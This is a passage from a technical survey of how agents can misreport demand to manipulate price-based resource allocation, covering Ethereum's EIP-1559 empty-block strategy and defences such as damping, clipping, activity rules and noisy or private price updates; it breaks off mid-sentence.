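Myopia is a good approximation for a small proposer, because one with 1% of the blocks has a 1% chance of getting the next one, far below any threshold in the table. Roughgarden ties the assumption to decentralisation, and for longer horizons he considers the opposite extreme, a single proposer that controls every block. Such a proposer could cut the base fee by more than 90% with 18 empty blocks and then hold it there. He concludes that the obstacles to such manipulation look as strong as under Ethereum's earlier system, in which users bid for space. A monopolist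 could exploit that system too, so the comparison doesn't show that a large proposer would gain nothing.

Azouvi and colleagues reply that block production is concentrated, citing a 2023 measurement in which one entity had more than 30% of the stake, just above the threshold in their main example. A pool of that size matters only if one operator chooses the contents of all its blocks. Azouvi and colleagues also point out that proposers must lock up at least 32 ether, worth over \$50,000 at the time, and need some expertise, so they are unlikely to ignore the future.

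Their strongest point is that proposers know some of their turns in advance. As of 2023, Ethereum's proposers learned their slots 32 to 62 blocks ahead. A proposer can therefore avoid gambling by submitting an empty block only when it knows it also has the next slot. With two slots in a row and a base fee of 100, it earns 14.5 per unit of gas instead of 8. At $\alpha = 0.5$, this is profitable whenever tips are below 1/12 of the base fee, whatever the proposer's share.

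The proposer's share then affects only how often the opportunity arises. A proposer with 5% of the blocks can expect two or more in a row between two and three times per 1,000 blocks. If it used every opportunity, it would earn about 8% more in tips, nearly the same percentage gain as a proposer with 30% of the blocks that has to gamble. With advance knowledge, the larger proposer would earn about 58% more. These figures are calculated by extending the model of Azouvi and colleagues, including its assumptions that users raise their tips and that the fee recovers between attempts. They suggest that the 28% threshold protects Ethereum less than it seems to.

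*Online Block Packing and Multidimensional EIP-1559* (2025) treats the proposer of a block as the party that fills it, though it notes that the two can differ. A separate builder that wanted an empty block would have to pay the proposer for the lost tips, as in the bribe above, and would profit only if it also built the next block. Knowing who will propose the next block helps such a builder only if it can rely on that proposer to choose it.

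Some theoretical guarantees exclude this manipulation by assumption. The welfare results in *On the Welfare of EIP-1559 with Patient Bidders* allow adversarial proposers but assume they keep adding eligible transactions until no more fit. A proposer who produces an empty block while an eligible transaction is waiting violates that assumption.

### The evidence as of 2026

The evidence for the empty-block strategy comes from a model and a simulation. For each setting, Azouvi and colleagues averaged 10,000 simulated runs, each starting with an empty block from X and ending when the base fee had recovered to 99% of its usual level. They used no transaction data from the chain, so their results show that the strategy could be profitable but not whether anyone has used it. Berger and colleagues also describe this work as an analysis of an attack whose expected profit grows with the adjustment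 rate.

Real use of this manipulation would be recognisable on the chain as an empty block followed by a target-sized block from the same proposer, with unusually high tips in the second block. A single instance would prove little, since a proposer may have other reasons for an empty block.

The adjustment factor is still 1/8, so the threshold formula still applies, and changes to the target block size don't affect it. The 28% figure is less certain because it depends on an illustrative ratio of tips to the base fee. The figures for stake share and advance notice of slots are from 2023. A busy period with high tips could make the strategy unprofitable for everyone, while a quiet period could make it profitable for a proposer with 15% of the blocks.

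Other blockchains, including Arbitrum, Base, Optimism, Avalanche and Robinhood Chain, have adopted variants of the rule, and the same manipulation would be worth different amounts on each. Berger and colleagues give parameters similar to those recently used on Robinhood Chain, which updates its price every second. With those parameters, a full second raises the price by 20%, but an empty second lowers it by at most about 8%, so an empty block would lower the price less than on Ethereum. Azouvi and colleagues propose changing Ethereum's rule to respond to a weighted average of past block sizes, which would also make a single empty block less valuable.

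## Damping the price update

Damping means changing the update rule so that a single report moves the price less or moves it later. The coordinator can use a smaller step size, respond to an average of several past rounds instead of the latest one, or hold the price fixed for many rounds between updates. None requires new information from the components, so damping is an easy defence to try first.

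### Why a steady misreport survives

Suppose component 1 reports 1/3 in every round, as in the example of Tanaka and colleagues, and component 2 takes prices as given. Excess demand is then $\tfrac{1}{3} - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}$, so the update rule becomes

$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \lambda + \gamma\Big(\frac{1}{3} - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Big).$$

Subtracting 2/3 from both sides gives

$$\lambda_{\text{new}} - \frac{2}{3} = \Big(1 - \frac{\gamma}{2}\Big)\Big(\lambda - \frac{2}{3}\Big).$$

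Each round multiplies the gap between the price and 2/3 by $1 - \gamma/2$. This factor lies strictly between −1 and 1 for every step size $\gamma$ between 0 and 4, so the price converges to 2/3 and component 1 keeps its saving of 1/12. A small step only slows convergence. This range of step sizes is twice as wide as the honest range of 0 to 2 because a component that always sends the same number adds nothing to the price swings.

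Averaging excess demand over rounds doesn't change where the price can settle. Once the price and the reports are constant, the average equals the current excess demand, so the price can settle only where reported demand equals capacity. A rule that updates every tenth round applies the same formula less often and settles at the same price.

If the coordinator allocates in every round, damping does increase the loss a component bears before it gains from misreporting. Suppose the price begins at its honest level of 1. In the first round, component 1 uses 1/3 of a unit at that price and bears a net cost of 0.778, compared with 0.75 if it were honest. It comes out ahead only once the price has fallen for long enough, which by direct calculation takes 4 rounds with a step size of 1/2, 26 with 1/20, and about 120 with 1/100. A component that expects to leave sooner has no reason to misreport.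 If the coordinator waits for convergence before allocating, this early loss disappears, because the early reports don't determine any allocation.

### The reward for a one-round sacrifice

Damping can therefore work only against manipulation of the path that the price takes. Even there, it does less than it seems to. Suppose the price is at 1 and component 1 cuts its request by $\delta$ for one round, then behaves honestly. The next price is lower by $\gamma\delta$, and each later round closes a fraction $\gamma$ of the gap. The price reductions add up to

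$$\gamma\delta\big(1 + (1-\gamma) + (1-\gamma)^2 + \cdots\big) = \delta.$$

Component 1 buys about half a unit in each round, so it eventually saves about $\delta/2$ whatever the step size. A smaller step spreads the same reward over more rounds.

This matters only to a component that gives later rounds less weight. Let $w$ be the weight component 1 gives each round relative to the previous one. The table shows the most component 1 can gain from a single cut, calculated directly.

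| Step size | $w = 0.9$ | $w = 0.99$ | $w = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.045 | 0.065 | 0.068 |
| 1/20 | 0.006 | 0.044 | 0.063 |
| 1/100 | 0.0004 | 0.015 | 0.063 |

Cutting the step size from 1/2 to 1/100 removes about 99% of the gain when the component has $w = 0.9$, but only 8% when it is fully patient.

Holding the price fixed for 20 rounds and then updating it from the average report also relies on the component's impatience. A component with $w = 0.9$ gives the next price period about 12% as much weight as the current one. The coordinator must use the average, though. If it uses only the last report before each update, the result is worse than with no damping, because component 1 can report honestly for 19 rounds, cut its request in the twentieth, and get a lower price for the next 20.

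How much damping hinders a component that waits for the last round of a capped run depends on the starting price. When the price started at 2 and the step size was 1/2, component 1 could bring the tenth price down to 0.15 by requesting nothing. With a step size of 1/20, the tenth price would be 1.59, compared with 1.63 if component 1 were honest, and the tactic would save it less than 0.01. But if the price starts at zero, component 1 only has to keep it there, which damping does not prevent.

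### Three changes to Ethereum's fee rule

Azouvi and colleagues consider damping as a remedy for the empty-block strategy, in which proposer X gives up one block's tips to lower Ethereum's base fee. In their main example, the base fee is 100, the usual tip is 4, and X gives users a discount worth half the tip.

The simplest remedy is to halve the adjustment factor from 1/8 to 1/16. The share of blocks that X needs then rises from

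$$\frac{0.04}{0.125 + 0.02} \approx 28\% \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{0.04}{0.0625 + 0.02} \approx 48\%.$$

The threshold doesn't quite double, because X's income in the later blocks includes the half of the ordinary tip that it still collects. The change also reduces the gain over honesty for a proposer that knows in advance that it has two blocks in a row. That gain falls from 6.5 to 0.25 per unit of gas, so the strategy is barely profitable at this level of tips.

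Another idea is to keep the factor at 1/8 but respond to the average size of the last two blocks. An empty block then lowers the fee by only 1/16, to 93.75. But the empty block also counts in the next average, so even if the next proposer fills its block to the maximum of twice the target, the average only reaches the target and the fee stays at 93.75. Under the current rule, a full block would have brought the fee back to 98.4. So if X misses the next block and gets the one after, its discount is 6.25 instead of about 1.6. If X gets the next block and fills it to the target, the average is still below target and the fee falls again, to 87.9, almost as low as under the current rule.

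Azouvi and colleagues conclude that the two-block average makes the attack more profitable, because the second opportunity more than makes up for the smaller discount in the first. They argue this from the example and did not simulate it. The conclusion may be slightly too strong. If X has 40% of the blocks and honest proposers always fill theirs completely, I calculate that X's expected gain per attack is about 2.2, compared with 2.7 under the current rule. (Both figures are per unit of gas in a target-sized block.) On these assumptions, the two-block average gives little protection but doesn't make the attack more profitable.

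Their own proposal is a weighted average over all past blocks, in which the weights shrink geometrically:

$$s_{\text{avg}}[i] = (1-q)\,s[i] + q\,s_{\text{avg}}[i-1].$$

The protocol needs to store only one extra number. With $q = 1/2$, an empty block lowers the fee to 15/16 of its normal level, the same as with the two-block average. If the next block is full, the new average is 1.25 times the target, because the full block has a weight of 1/2, the empty one 1/4, and the earlier target-sized blocks 1/4 in total. The fee therefore rises by 1/32, to 495/512 of its normal level, or about 96.7%. X's discount in the block after the full one is 3.3, compared with 6.25 under the two-block average.

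| Rule | Fee after an empty block | Fee after a full block follows | Full blocks needed to double the fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current rule, factor 1/8 | 87.5 | 98.4 | 6 |
| Factor 1/16 | 93.75 | 99.6 | 12 |
| Two-block average | 93.75 | 93.75 | 7 |
| Geometric average, $q = 1/2$ | 93.75 | 96.7 | 7 |

The last column follows from formulas that Azouvi and colleagues use to measure response time. After $k$ full blocks in a row, the geometric rule has multiplied the fee by the product of the terms $1 + \phi(1-q^j)$ for $j$ from 1 to $k$, where $\phi$ is the adjustment factor. The terms soon approach $1+\phi$, so the rule slows the fee's rise only at the start. With $q = 1/2$, a hundredfold rise takes 41 full blocks instead of 40. Halving $\phi$ instead would increase the number to 76.

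### What the simulations assume

Azouvi and colleagues tested the geometric rule with $q$ set to 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, using 10,000 runs per setting. In each run, X proposed an empty block and then had a probability equal to its share of receiving each later block. X filled these later blocks to the target, while honest proposers filled theirs to the maximum. They compared X's average earnings with what it would have earned honestly from the same random draws. They varied X's share with the tip fixed at 1/25 of the base fee, and varied the tip with X's share fixed at 40%.

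The geometric average made the attack much less profitable than under the current rule, and in some settings made it unprofitable. With a 40% share and $q = 1/2$, direct calculation on the same assumptions gives an expected gain of about 0.6, down from 2.7. Halving the factor would deter the attack better, turning the gain into a loss of about 1.2, but would double the response time.

The assumption that honest blocks are always full probably makes all these remedies look more effective than they are. Full blocks restore the fee almost at once, however small the discount. With Roughgarden's illustrative demand curve, a smaller discount attracts fewer extra transactions, so the fee takes longer to recover. If only honest blocks follow the empty one, the discounts in later blocks add up to about 77 with a factor of 1/8 and about 74 with 1/16. Averaging gives a similar total. As in the two-component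 example, the fee recovers fully only after later blocks have used about as much extra gas as the empty block left unused. A large proposer that gets turns throughout the recovery can collect much of the discount under any of these rules.

### The slower side leads

A more general argument for damping depends on which side adapts to the other. In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) studied a decision-maker that keeps updating a predictive model, such as a spam filter, while the people it classifies adapt to the model. They argue that whoever updates more slowly becomes the leader. If spammers rewrite their emails once a week and the filter retrains every few hours, the filter will adapt long before their next move, so the spammers do best to choose emails that lead to the most favourable new filter. They do best to get past the existing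 filter if it stays in place for months.

Surge pricing shows how a decision-maker that reacts quickly can become the follower instead of the leader. Zrnic and colleagues cite a study of ride-sharing drivers who logged off together to create a shortage. The pricing algorithm raised fares in response, and the drivers logged back on to earn the higher fares.

Their theorems make the argument precise for large differences in speed. A slow decision-maker approaches the outcome it would choose as a Stackelberg leader, and a fast one approaches the outcome the agents would choose if they led. The slow decision-maker needs a method that tries slightly altered models and learns from the resulting losses. This method learns slowly, since the guaranteed bound on its average loss relative to the leader's outcome shrinks with the fourth root of the number of updates. Halving the bound takes 16 times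 as many updates.

For a price-setting coordinator, this suggests holding each price long enough for the components to settle into their best response to it. A component that treated each price as permanent would report honestly, and the ordinary update rule would then lead to the honest price. But two of the assumptions are doubtful for a leading component. Zrnic and colleagues assume that the agents' pace is fixed and only the decision-maker can choose its own, whereas component 1 can decide to report 1/3 forever, so no coordinator can be slower than it is. They also define rational behaviour under a slow decision-maker as doing well against the current model, which ignores the effect on the next model that a patient component would consider.

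They also found that both sides can do better when the agents lead. In a linear regression example where agents can shift their features by up to 2 units and the true coefficients have length 1, the decision-maker's loss from manipulation is 0.4 when it leads and 0.25 when the agents lead. The agents also do better in the second case. In the two-component example, both components prefer the outcome in which component 1 leads, but a coordinator minimizing total resource cost does not.

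### How long the coordinator has to wait

Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, calculate how slow a learner must be to make manipulation unattractive. They assume that the agent discounts the future, giving each round $w$ times the weight of the one before, with $w$ below 1. The discount may reflect the chance that the agent will leave, or a preference for immediate rewards. The learner waits $D$ rounds before it uses any response. If the most the agent can earn in a round is 1, everything it could gain from round $D$ onwards is worth at most

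$$\frac{w^D}{1-w}.$$

It will never sacrifice more than this in the current round. To keep the sacrifice below $\varepsilon$, a delay of

$$D = \left\lceil \frac{1}{1-w}\,\log\frac{1}{(1-w)\,\varepsilon} \right\rceil$$

is enough. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that means 70 rounds when $w = 0.9$, 922 when $w = 0.99$, and 11,513 when $w = 0.999$. As $w$ approaches 1, the delay grows without limit, and for a component that weighs all rounds equally, the argument gives no protection at all.

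A component can also misreport substantially while sacrificing little. In the two-component example, component 1 sacrifices only $\delta^2$ in the same round when it cuts its demand by $\delta$, so a limit of $\varepsilon = 0.01$ on the sacrifice still permits a cut of 0.1, a fifth of its honest demand. To hold the cut to 0.01, the coordinator needs $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, which raises the delay to 116 rounds even when $w = 0.9$. The learner must therefore handle responses that are only approximately honest, and Haghtalab and colleagues devote much of their work to algorithms that can do this.

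A delayed price tends to overshoot because it responds to old reports. With a delay of 70 rounds, honest components in the example converge only if the step size is below about 0.023. The coordinator can avoid this by holding the price for 70 rounds, then updating it once using all the reports from those rounds. Haghtalab and colleagues show that learning in batches and learning with a delay are nearly equivalent, with losses that differ by at most a factor of two. Running $D$ copies of a learning algorithm in turn can multiply the total loss by $D$, but in problems such as pricing with unknown demand, their schedule instead adds a loss roughly proportional to $1/(1-w)$. Most of their algorithms require the learner to know $w$, which a coordinator would have to guess.

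### The cost of responding late

A damped price also responds slowly to honest changes in demand. In the two-component example, each price change equals the step size times that round's excess demand, so the total overuse while the price adjusts is the total price change divided by the step size. Suppose component 2's honest demand rises to $1.2 - \lambda/2$. The market-clearing price rises from 1 to 1.2, and the components overuse the resource by a total of 0.4 units with a step size of 1/2, 4 units with 1/20, and 20 units with 1/100. The excess never exceeds 0.2 in any round, an excess that a long-run budget might absorb but a power line might not.

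Dai and colleagues call this loss in their setting a "price of incentives". With infrequent updates, their baseline mechanism guarantees a total loss of order $T^{2/3}$ over $T$ rounds, while $T^{1/2}$ is possible when nobody is strategic. Ignoring constants, these losses are 10,000 and 1,000 over a million rounds. Their improved mechanism closes most of the gap by predicting demand, but it relies on payments and random checks as well as frozen prices to keep reports nearly truthful.

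No single speed suits every condition. Azouvi and colleagues cite measurements by Reijsbergen and colleagues suggesting that Ethereum's factor of 1/8 is too low when demand rises sharply and too high when demand is stable. Berger and colleagues point out that the right speed also depends on which limit the price enforces. When a blockchain exceeds the processing capacity of its computers, the weaker ones can fall many seconds behind the rest, so the price must respond fast. When the limit is on how much data the chain accumulates over a month, a few busy blocks hardly matter. In either case, users prefer smooth prices, partly because a sudden rise can make the fee they were quoted too low before their transaction goes through.

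Robinhood Chain's price update combines a fast part and a slow part. With the parameters Berger and colleagues give, the fast part responds to use above 60 million units of gas per second and the slow part to use above 10 million. If use stays at 60 million, the slow part takes about 3.3 hours to double the price. A second with no use lowers the slow part by only about 0.001%, so briefly withholding use gains almost nothing from the slow part.

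However, a price that adjusts slowly is easier to exploit with a burst of use. The group of users that saved its extra use for the last two of ten rounds paid 12.27 at Ethereum's adjustment rate, only 0.27 above the minimum. If Ethereum halved the rate, the same pattern would cost 12.13, so the users would pay about half as much for exceeding the target. Berger and colleagues suggest that a designer who wants a slow price can compensate by setting the target below the level of use they want to enforce.

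## Clipping and consistency rules for reports

A damped coordinator still accepts every report it receives. It can also limit the reports and the prices themselves, and four such limits are easy to confuse:

- A movement cap limits how far the price can change in one round.
- A floor and a ceiling limit the price itself.
- A report bound sets the smallest and largest demand that a component may send.
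- A consistency rule limits how a component's demand may change when the price changes.

The first three are forms of clipping, which replaces a number outside the permitted range with the nearest one inside it. A consistency rule compares a component's reports with one another.

### Capping the price movement

Like damping, a movement cap doesn't change the fixed point. Suppose the price is 1, the step size is 1/2, and component 1 starts reporting 1/3 in every round. A cap of 0.05 slows the price's fall for the first three rounds, but the price still settles at 2/3, as it would without the cap.

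The cap limits how much a component can gain from a single false report. Without it, component 1 can gain up to 0.068 by cutting its request for one round. With a cap of 0.02, cutting the request by more than 0.04 doesn't lower the price any further, and the component can gain at most 0.019. A cap also helps when the step size is large. At a step size of 3/2, component 1 could beat its best steady misreport by 0.022 per round by alternating its reports. A cap of 0.1 reduces this gain to about 0.0003, because the gain shrinks with the square of the price swing. Ethereum's rule caps the price change at 12.5% per block, and the empty-block strategy works within that limit.

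The cap makes honest components overuse the resource more when the starting price is far from where it settles. Without a cap, starting from a price of 0, they overuse the resource by 2 units in total before the price settles. With a cap of 0.02, the price rises for about 50 rounds and the total overuse is about 25.5 units.

An extreme form of clipping ignores the size of the excess and moves the price by a set amount in the direction of the excess. Turan, Uribe and colleagues (2020), in *On Robustness of the Normalized Subgradient Method with Randomly Corrupted Subgradients*, study this method when an adversary can replace the signal with any value, but only in randomly chosen rounds. If the steps shrink in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and the chance of corruption is below one half, a single price converges to the right value. With several prices the threshold can be lower, as in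 their four-coordinate example, where it is one third.

The theorem doesn't cover a component that misreports in every round. At any price between 2/3 and 1, a report of 1/3 makes a true shortage look like a surplus, so the price falls to 2/3 under this method too.

Gösgens and Van Parys (2025), in *Subgradient Methods for Nonsmooth Convex Functions with Adversarial Errors*, let the adversary choose when to introduce errors but limit the sum of their squares. If the square root of that sum is 20 times the largest honest signal, the final shortfall from the optimal value under standard constant steps can be at least 50 times the error-free guarantee. Their redesigned steps, which are more cautious early in the run than late, keep it to at most 21 times. This could help against a component that steers the price with a few well-timed reports. But a steady misreport of 1/3 adds the same error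 in every round once the price has settled, so the total grows with the length of the run and the guarantee no longer shrinks to zero.

### A floor and a ceiling on the price

Of the three clipping limits, a price floor acts most directly on the steady misreport, because the misreport benefits component 1 only if the price falls. Suppose idle capacity does no harm and the coordinator never lets the price drop below 0.9. Component 1's best report is then 0.45, which brings the price to the floor. This saves it 0.0425 compared with reporting honestly, about half of the 1/12 it would save without a floor. A floor of 1 would remove the gain.

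The coordinator needs a rough estimate of the honest price before it can set such a floor. If component 2's honest demand falls to $0.8 - \lambda/2$, the price should drop to 0.8. A floor of 0.9 would leave a tenth of the capacity idle and raise the total resource cost by 0.085, more than the 0.056 that component 1's manipulation wastes.

A price ceiling limits the harm from overstated demand, but it can leave the coordinator with more demand than it can serve. If nobody pays and component 1 always asks for a full unit, a ceiling of 1.2 keeps component 2's demand at 0.4 instead of 0. Total demand stays at 1.4, so the coordinator needs another way to ration the capacity.

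A softer alternative is a penalty that pulls the price down more strongly as it rises. Wang, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Online Resource Allocation*, use one to keep the price from growing so large that the updates become unstable. In the two-component example, if each update subtracted a tenth of the price from the excess, honest components would settle at a price of 0.909 and use 9% more than the capacity.

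Spectrum auctions have long used reserve prices as price floors. Ausubel and Baranov (2014), in *Market Design and the Evolution of the Combinatorial Clock Auction*, describe a format in which the auctioneer raises prices until demand fits supply and then takes a final round of bids on packages of licences. Early versions required only that a winner's payment reach the sum of the reserve prices in its package. If competition for one licence had already pushed the payment high enough to cover the reserve on another, the winner could add the second licence for nothing. Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom later applied the reserve to each licence separately. A coordinator with several resources would likewise need a floor on each price, since a floor on the total bill leaves the same loophole.

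### Bounding each report

Suppose the coordinator clips every report to between 0.2 and 0.8. If nobody pays, component 1 can no longer take everything. It reports 0.8, the price rises to 1.6 instead of 2, and the total resource cost is 0.68 instead of 1. The steady misreport of 1/3 is within the bounds, so clipping does not affect it. A lower bound of 0.45 would halve the gain, as the price floor did, but it would also force an honest component that needed only 0.3 to report more.

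The bounds don't even stop the last-round jump. At a price of 0, component 2 honestly requests a full unit, which the coordinator clips to 0.8. If component 1 reports 0.2, the total equals the capacity, so the price stays at 0 until component 1 raises its request in the last round. Without clipping, component 2's request would have pushed the total above capacity and raised the price.

### Filtering out unusual reports

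The coordinator can also judge each report against the others instead of fixing the bounds in advance. The simplest filter is a trimmed mean, which drops a set number of the highest and lowest reports and averages the rest. *Resilient Primal-Dual Optimization Algorithms for Distributed Resource Allocation* (Turan, Uribe and colleagues, 2020) uses a filter that averages the reports nearest the median. A third approach keeps every report but pulls distant ones closer before averaging, which reduces their influence. Wang and colleagues combine several such methods for networks with no central coordinator, where each agent keeps its own copy of the price and filters the prices its neighbours send.

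These filters come from research on malicious nodes and altered messages. Uribe, Wai and Alizadeh (2019) explicitly treat the agents as price-takers in *Resilient Distributed Optimization Algorithms for Resource Allocation*. A leading component is harder to filter out because its most profitable report is close to an honest one.

Suppose ten components share 5 units. The leading component reports about 0.455, and the others honestly demand about 0.505 each. If the honest components are identical, the report of 0.455 is the farthest from the median, so the coordinator's filter drops it and the leading component can't move the price.

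Now suppose the honest demands are spread evenly from 0.1 below 0.505 to 0.1 above it. The report of 0.455 is well inside that range and pulls the median down a little, so the honest component with the greatest need now has the report farthest from the median. If the coordinator drops that report, the manipulation becomes more profitable. By direct calculation, the price settles at 0.964, compared with 0.990 without a filter, and true demand exceeds the capacity by 0.118. A trimmed mean that drops one report from each end does less harm, but it still keeps the false report, and the price settles at 0.987.

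The proven bound is too loose to show that filtering helps here. Turan and colleagues prove that, with one false report in ten, the error of the filtered average is at most 0.45 times the largest distance between an honest report and the honest average, or 0.045 in this example. The leading component shifts the plain average by only 0.005.

Filters of this kind assume that honest reports are similar and that most reports are honest. In the two-component example, the single leading component is half the population, so the coordinator has no majority to compare it with. An operator that controls six of ten components can set the median. The coordinator must also know an upper limit on the share of false reports, and Turan and colleagues show the downside of caution when it knows this limit. Five electric cars share 25 kilowatts, and each should get 5. One car always reports 1 kilowatt, whatever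 it draws. A coordinator that accepts this report sets a price at which all five cars draw 6 kilowatts, which overloads the station.

The coordinator can't refuse to serve a car because it suspects a false report, so it reserves enough power for one car to charge at the highest rate any charger allows. Every car then gets 3.75 kilowatts, or 1.67 if the coordinator allows for two false reports. The reserve prevents the overload, but a leading component that uses exactly what it reports doesn't cause one.

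Even a well-designed filter leaves some error while the attack lasts. Wang and colleagues prove that the extra cost and the violation of the resource limit grow in proportion to the number of rounds, and describe this as inevitable.

A filter is more useful against price steering if it compares each component's report with that component's past reports. Turan and colleagues propose this for attacks that affect each component in fewer than half of the rounds in a window. With a window of 20 rounds, a one-round cut by component 1 would be an outlier among its own reports and wouldn't lower the price. This works even with two components. However, the filter never detects a steady misreport, and it takes about ten rounds to register an honest change in demand. In Turan and colleagues' simulations with 100 cars, the process still converged when a fifth of the messages were false, but it took much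 longer because it needed a longer window and smaller steps.

### Requiring one consistent objective

The strictest of the activity rules that auctioneers use against late bidding are revealed-preference rules, which require all of a bidder's requests to fit a single objective. Suppose a component with cost $v$ asks for $z$ at a price of $\lambda$ and for $z'$ at a price of $\lambda'$. If each request was the best one at its own price, then

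$$v(z) + \lambda z \le v(z') + \lambda z' \quad\text{and}\quad v(z') + \lambda' z' \le v(z) + \lambda' z.$$

Adding the two inequalities cancels the unknown costs and leaves

$$(\lambda' - \lambda)(z' - z) \le 0.$$

The price change times the demand change must not be positive. The coordinator can check this without knowing $v$. A jump in demand from 0 to 1 at an unchanged price passes because the product is zero, and a component with linear costs might honestly make such a jump. If the objective is strictly convex, each price has only one best demand, so the coordinator can also require equal requests at equal prices. The table applies this stricter rule to component 1's manipulations.

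| Reports of component 1 | Prices | Passes? |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 in every round | Any | Yes |
| 0, then 1 in the last round | 0 throughout | No |
| 1/2, then 1/4 for one round | 1 in both rounds | No |
| 0 for nine rounds, then 1 | Falling from 2 to 0.15 | Yes |
| 0.8, 0.467, 0.367, to stop the process early | 0, 0.4, 0.533 | Yes |
| 2/3 and 0 in turn, with a step size of 3/2 | 4/15 and 16/15 in turn | Yes |

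The rule forces component 1 to behave as though it had some fixed cost function, but that function may not be its real one. In the last row, component 1 imitates an honest component so sensitive to price that the process never converges. The fourth row shows why these rules suit auctions better than price updates. If the price can only rise, the rule stops every component from requesting more than before, which prevents a late jump. With price updates, the price can also fall, and component 1 can then raise its request without breaking the rule.

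In related work from control engineering, Nogueira and colleagues estimate the part of a controller's response that should stay constant and test whether it has changed.

### Evidence from spectrum auctions

Many spectrum auctions have used a simpler activity rule based on points. The auctioneer gives each licence a number of points, and the total for the licences a bidder bids on may never rise. Ausubel and Baranov consider these rules too weak because bidders can "park" by bidding on licences they don't want, which preserves their points for later. They also consider them too strong because, for any choice of points, there are values and prices at which the rule blocks an honest bid.

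A revealed-preference rule that compares only pairs of bids can leave a bidder in a dead end, where its only legal move is to drop out. This can happen only if the bidder's earlier bids broke a stricter test, the generalized axiom of revealed preference, which checks whole chains of choices for contradictions. Enforcing the stricter test from the start avoids dead ends and never blocks an honest bid. Ausubel and Baranov (2020), in *Revealed Preference and Activity Rules in Dynamic Auctions*, prove that it is essentially the only rule that does both while requiring demand to fall as prices rise. With a single resource, the pairwise rule is enough.

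These rules do not guarantee honest demands. In *Are Dynamic Vickrey Auctions Practical?*, Levin and Skrzypacz (2014) analysed the combinatorial clock auction for bidders with straight-line demand curves, as in the two-component example. They found equilibria in which bidders understate demand, overstate it, or bid to hurt their rivals. Actual bids may also be inconsistent, and Kroemer, Bichler and Goetzendorff (2015) examine how this affects the auction's efficiency in *(Un)expected Bidder Behavior in Spectrum Auctions*.

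### When needs really change

A consistency rule assumes that a component's objective stays the same. Suppose the price is 1, each component uses half the capacity, and component 2's needs then rise, so that it wants $a$ more units at every price. The strict rule forbids it from requesting more at an unchanged price, so the coordinator sees no excess demand, and the price and shares don't change. This wastes $a^2/2$ compared with the efficient shares. The rule doesn't prevent the steady misreport, and if $a$ is more than 1/3, it wastes more than that misreport does.

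A component with a fixed budget can also look dishonest even if its needs haven't changed. Suppose a department has 10 to spend, must buy one unit of memory, and spends the rest on computing time. If the price of memory rises from 4 to 7 and the price of computing time falls from 1 to 0.9, the department buys 3.3 units of computing time instead of 6, even though computing time has become cheaper. With several resources, the test multiplies each resource's price change by its change in demand and adds the results. Here the sum is positive, so the department fails. Ausubel and Baranov suggest relaxing the rule for bidders with budget constraints.

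These drawbacks are small if the coordinator allocates only after convergence, because needs seldom change within one run and the rule can start afresh with the next. A coordinator that allocates in every round for months would have to clear the record periodically, and a component could switch from one false cost function to another at each reset. With a reset every 20 rounds, for example, component 1 could make a one-round cut just before each reset and return to honest requests just after it.

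## Randomising or hiding the price update

A steady misreport can pass a consistency rule because it looks like some honest component's demand, but to choose a good one, component 1 has to predict how the price will respond. The coordinator can try to prevent accurate prediction by hiding the update rule or adding noise to it. If the rule is hidden but fixed, the same reports always lead to the same prices, whereas noise means they can lead to different prices even if everyone knows the rule.

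### Learning a hidden rule

When the price update follows a fixed rule, a component can learn from a few prices how its reports move the price, and it can even lower its net cost while learning. If component 1 holds its report at 0.4 to see where the price settles, its net cost at the settled price is 0.68, compared with 0.75 when it reports honestly. Drawing a new secret step size in every round wouldn't help, since the price would still settle at twice the report.

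The same problem arises when people adapt to an automated decision rule. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) considers hidden rules, such as those for credit scoring, that applicants try to learn and then game. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) describes the applicants in this model as learning from earlier cases and their outcomes. The 2021 paper defines the "price of opacity" as the extra prediction error from hiding the rule instead of publishing it, and gives a condition under which it is positive. Hiding the rule can increase error partly because a decision-maker can't easily anticipate applicants' behaviour without knowing what they believe about the rule. A price coordinator has less to lose from secrecy, because an honest price-taker needs to know only the current price.

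Hiding the stopping time is more useful than hiding the step size. Component 1's plan to request nothing until the last of four rounds works only if it knows which round is last. If the process might stop after any round, and no component gets more than it last requested, component 1 risks getting nothing and incurring a cost of 1.

### Noise that averages out

Suppose the coordinator allocates in every round and adds zero-mean noise to excess demand before each update. Component 1 can still imitate an honest component with cost $(z-\tfrac{2}{3})^2$. By direct calculation, the average price falls from 1 to 2/3, and component 1's average net cost is exactly 1/12 lower than if it were honest. This holds for any amount of noise that doesn't push the price or the demands against a limit. The average gain from a one-round cut of 1/4 is also unchanged.

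Noise makes each price harder to predict, but component 1 only needs to know the average effect of its reports. Noise would slow its learning and might deter a risk-averse component. But the coordinator can reduce the average gain only by making the price respond less to any one component's report.

### A privacy guarantee for prices

*Jointly Private Convex Programming* (Hsu, Huang and colleagues, 2014) shows how to do this with a method from data privacy. In one example, an electricity company schedules its customers' air conditioning. The company needs to know when customers are at home, but it shouldn't reveal one customer's absences to the others through the schedule or the prices.

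Their guarantee is called joint differential privacy. It means that changing one component's report barely changes the probability of anything that the other components see or receive. For any set $S$ of outcomes for the others,

$$\Pr[\text{outcome in } S \text{ after one report}] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{outcome in } S \text{ after another report}] + \delta,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the privacy parameter and $\delta$ is a small extra allowance. A component's own allocation may depend on its own report as much as necessary. Without this exception, the coordinator couldn't give more to the components that need more.

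The procedure is a noisy version of dual decomposition:

1. Each component submits its value function and its limits once.
2. The coordinator calculates every component's best demand at the current prices, adds bell-shaped noise to the excess demand and updates the prices, keeping them between zero and a ceiling.
3. After many rounds, it averages the prices and the allocations. If a component would be more than $\alpha$ better off with some other allocation at the average prices, the coordinator gives it its favourite one.
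4. Each component pays the average price for what it gets.

A lie could help a component by improving its allocation at given prices or by changing the prices. Step 3 limits the first gain to $\alpha$, because an honest component already gets nearly the best allocation for it at those prices. The noise limits the second. Combining the two, Hsu and colleagues prove that

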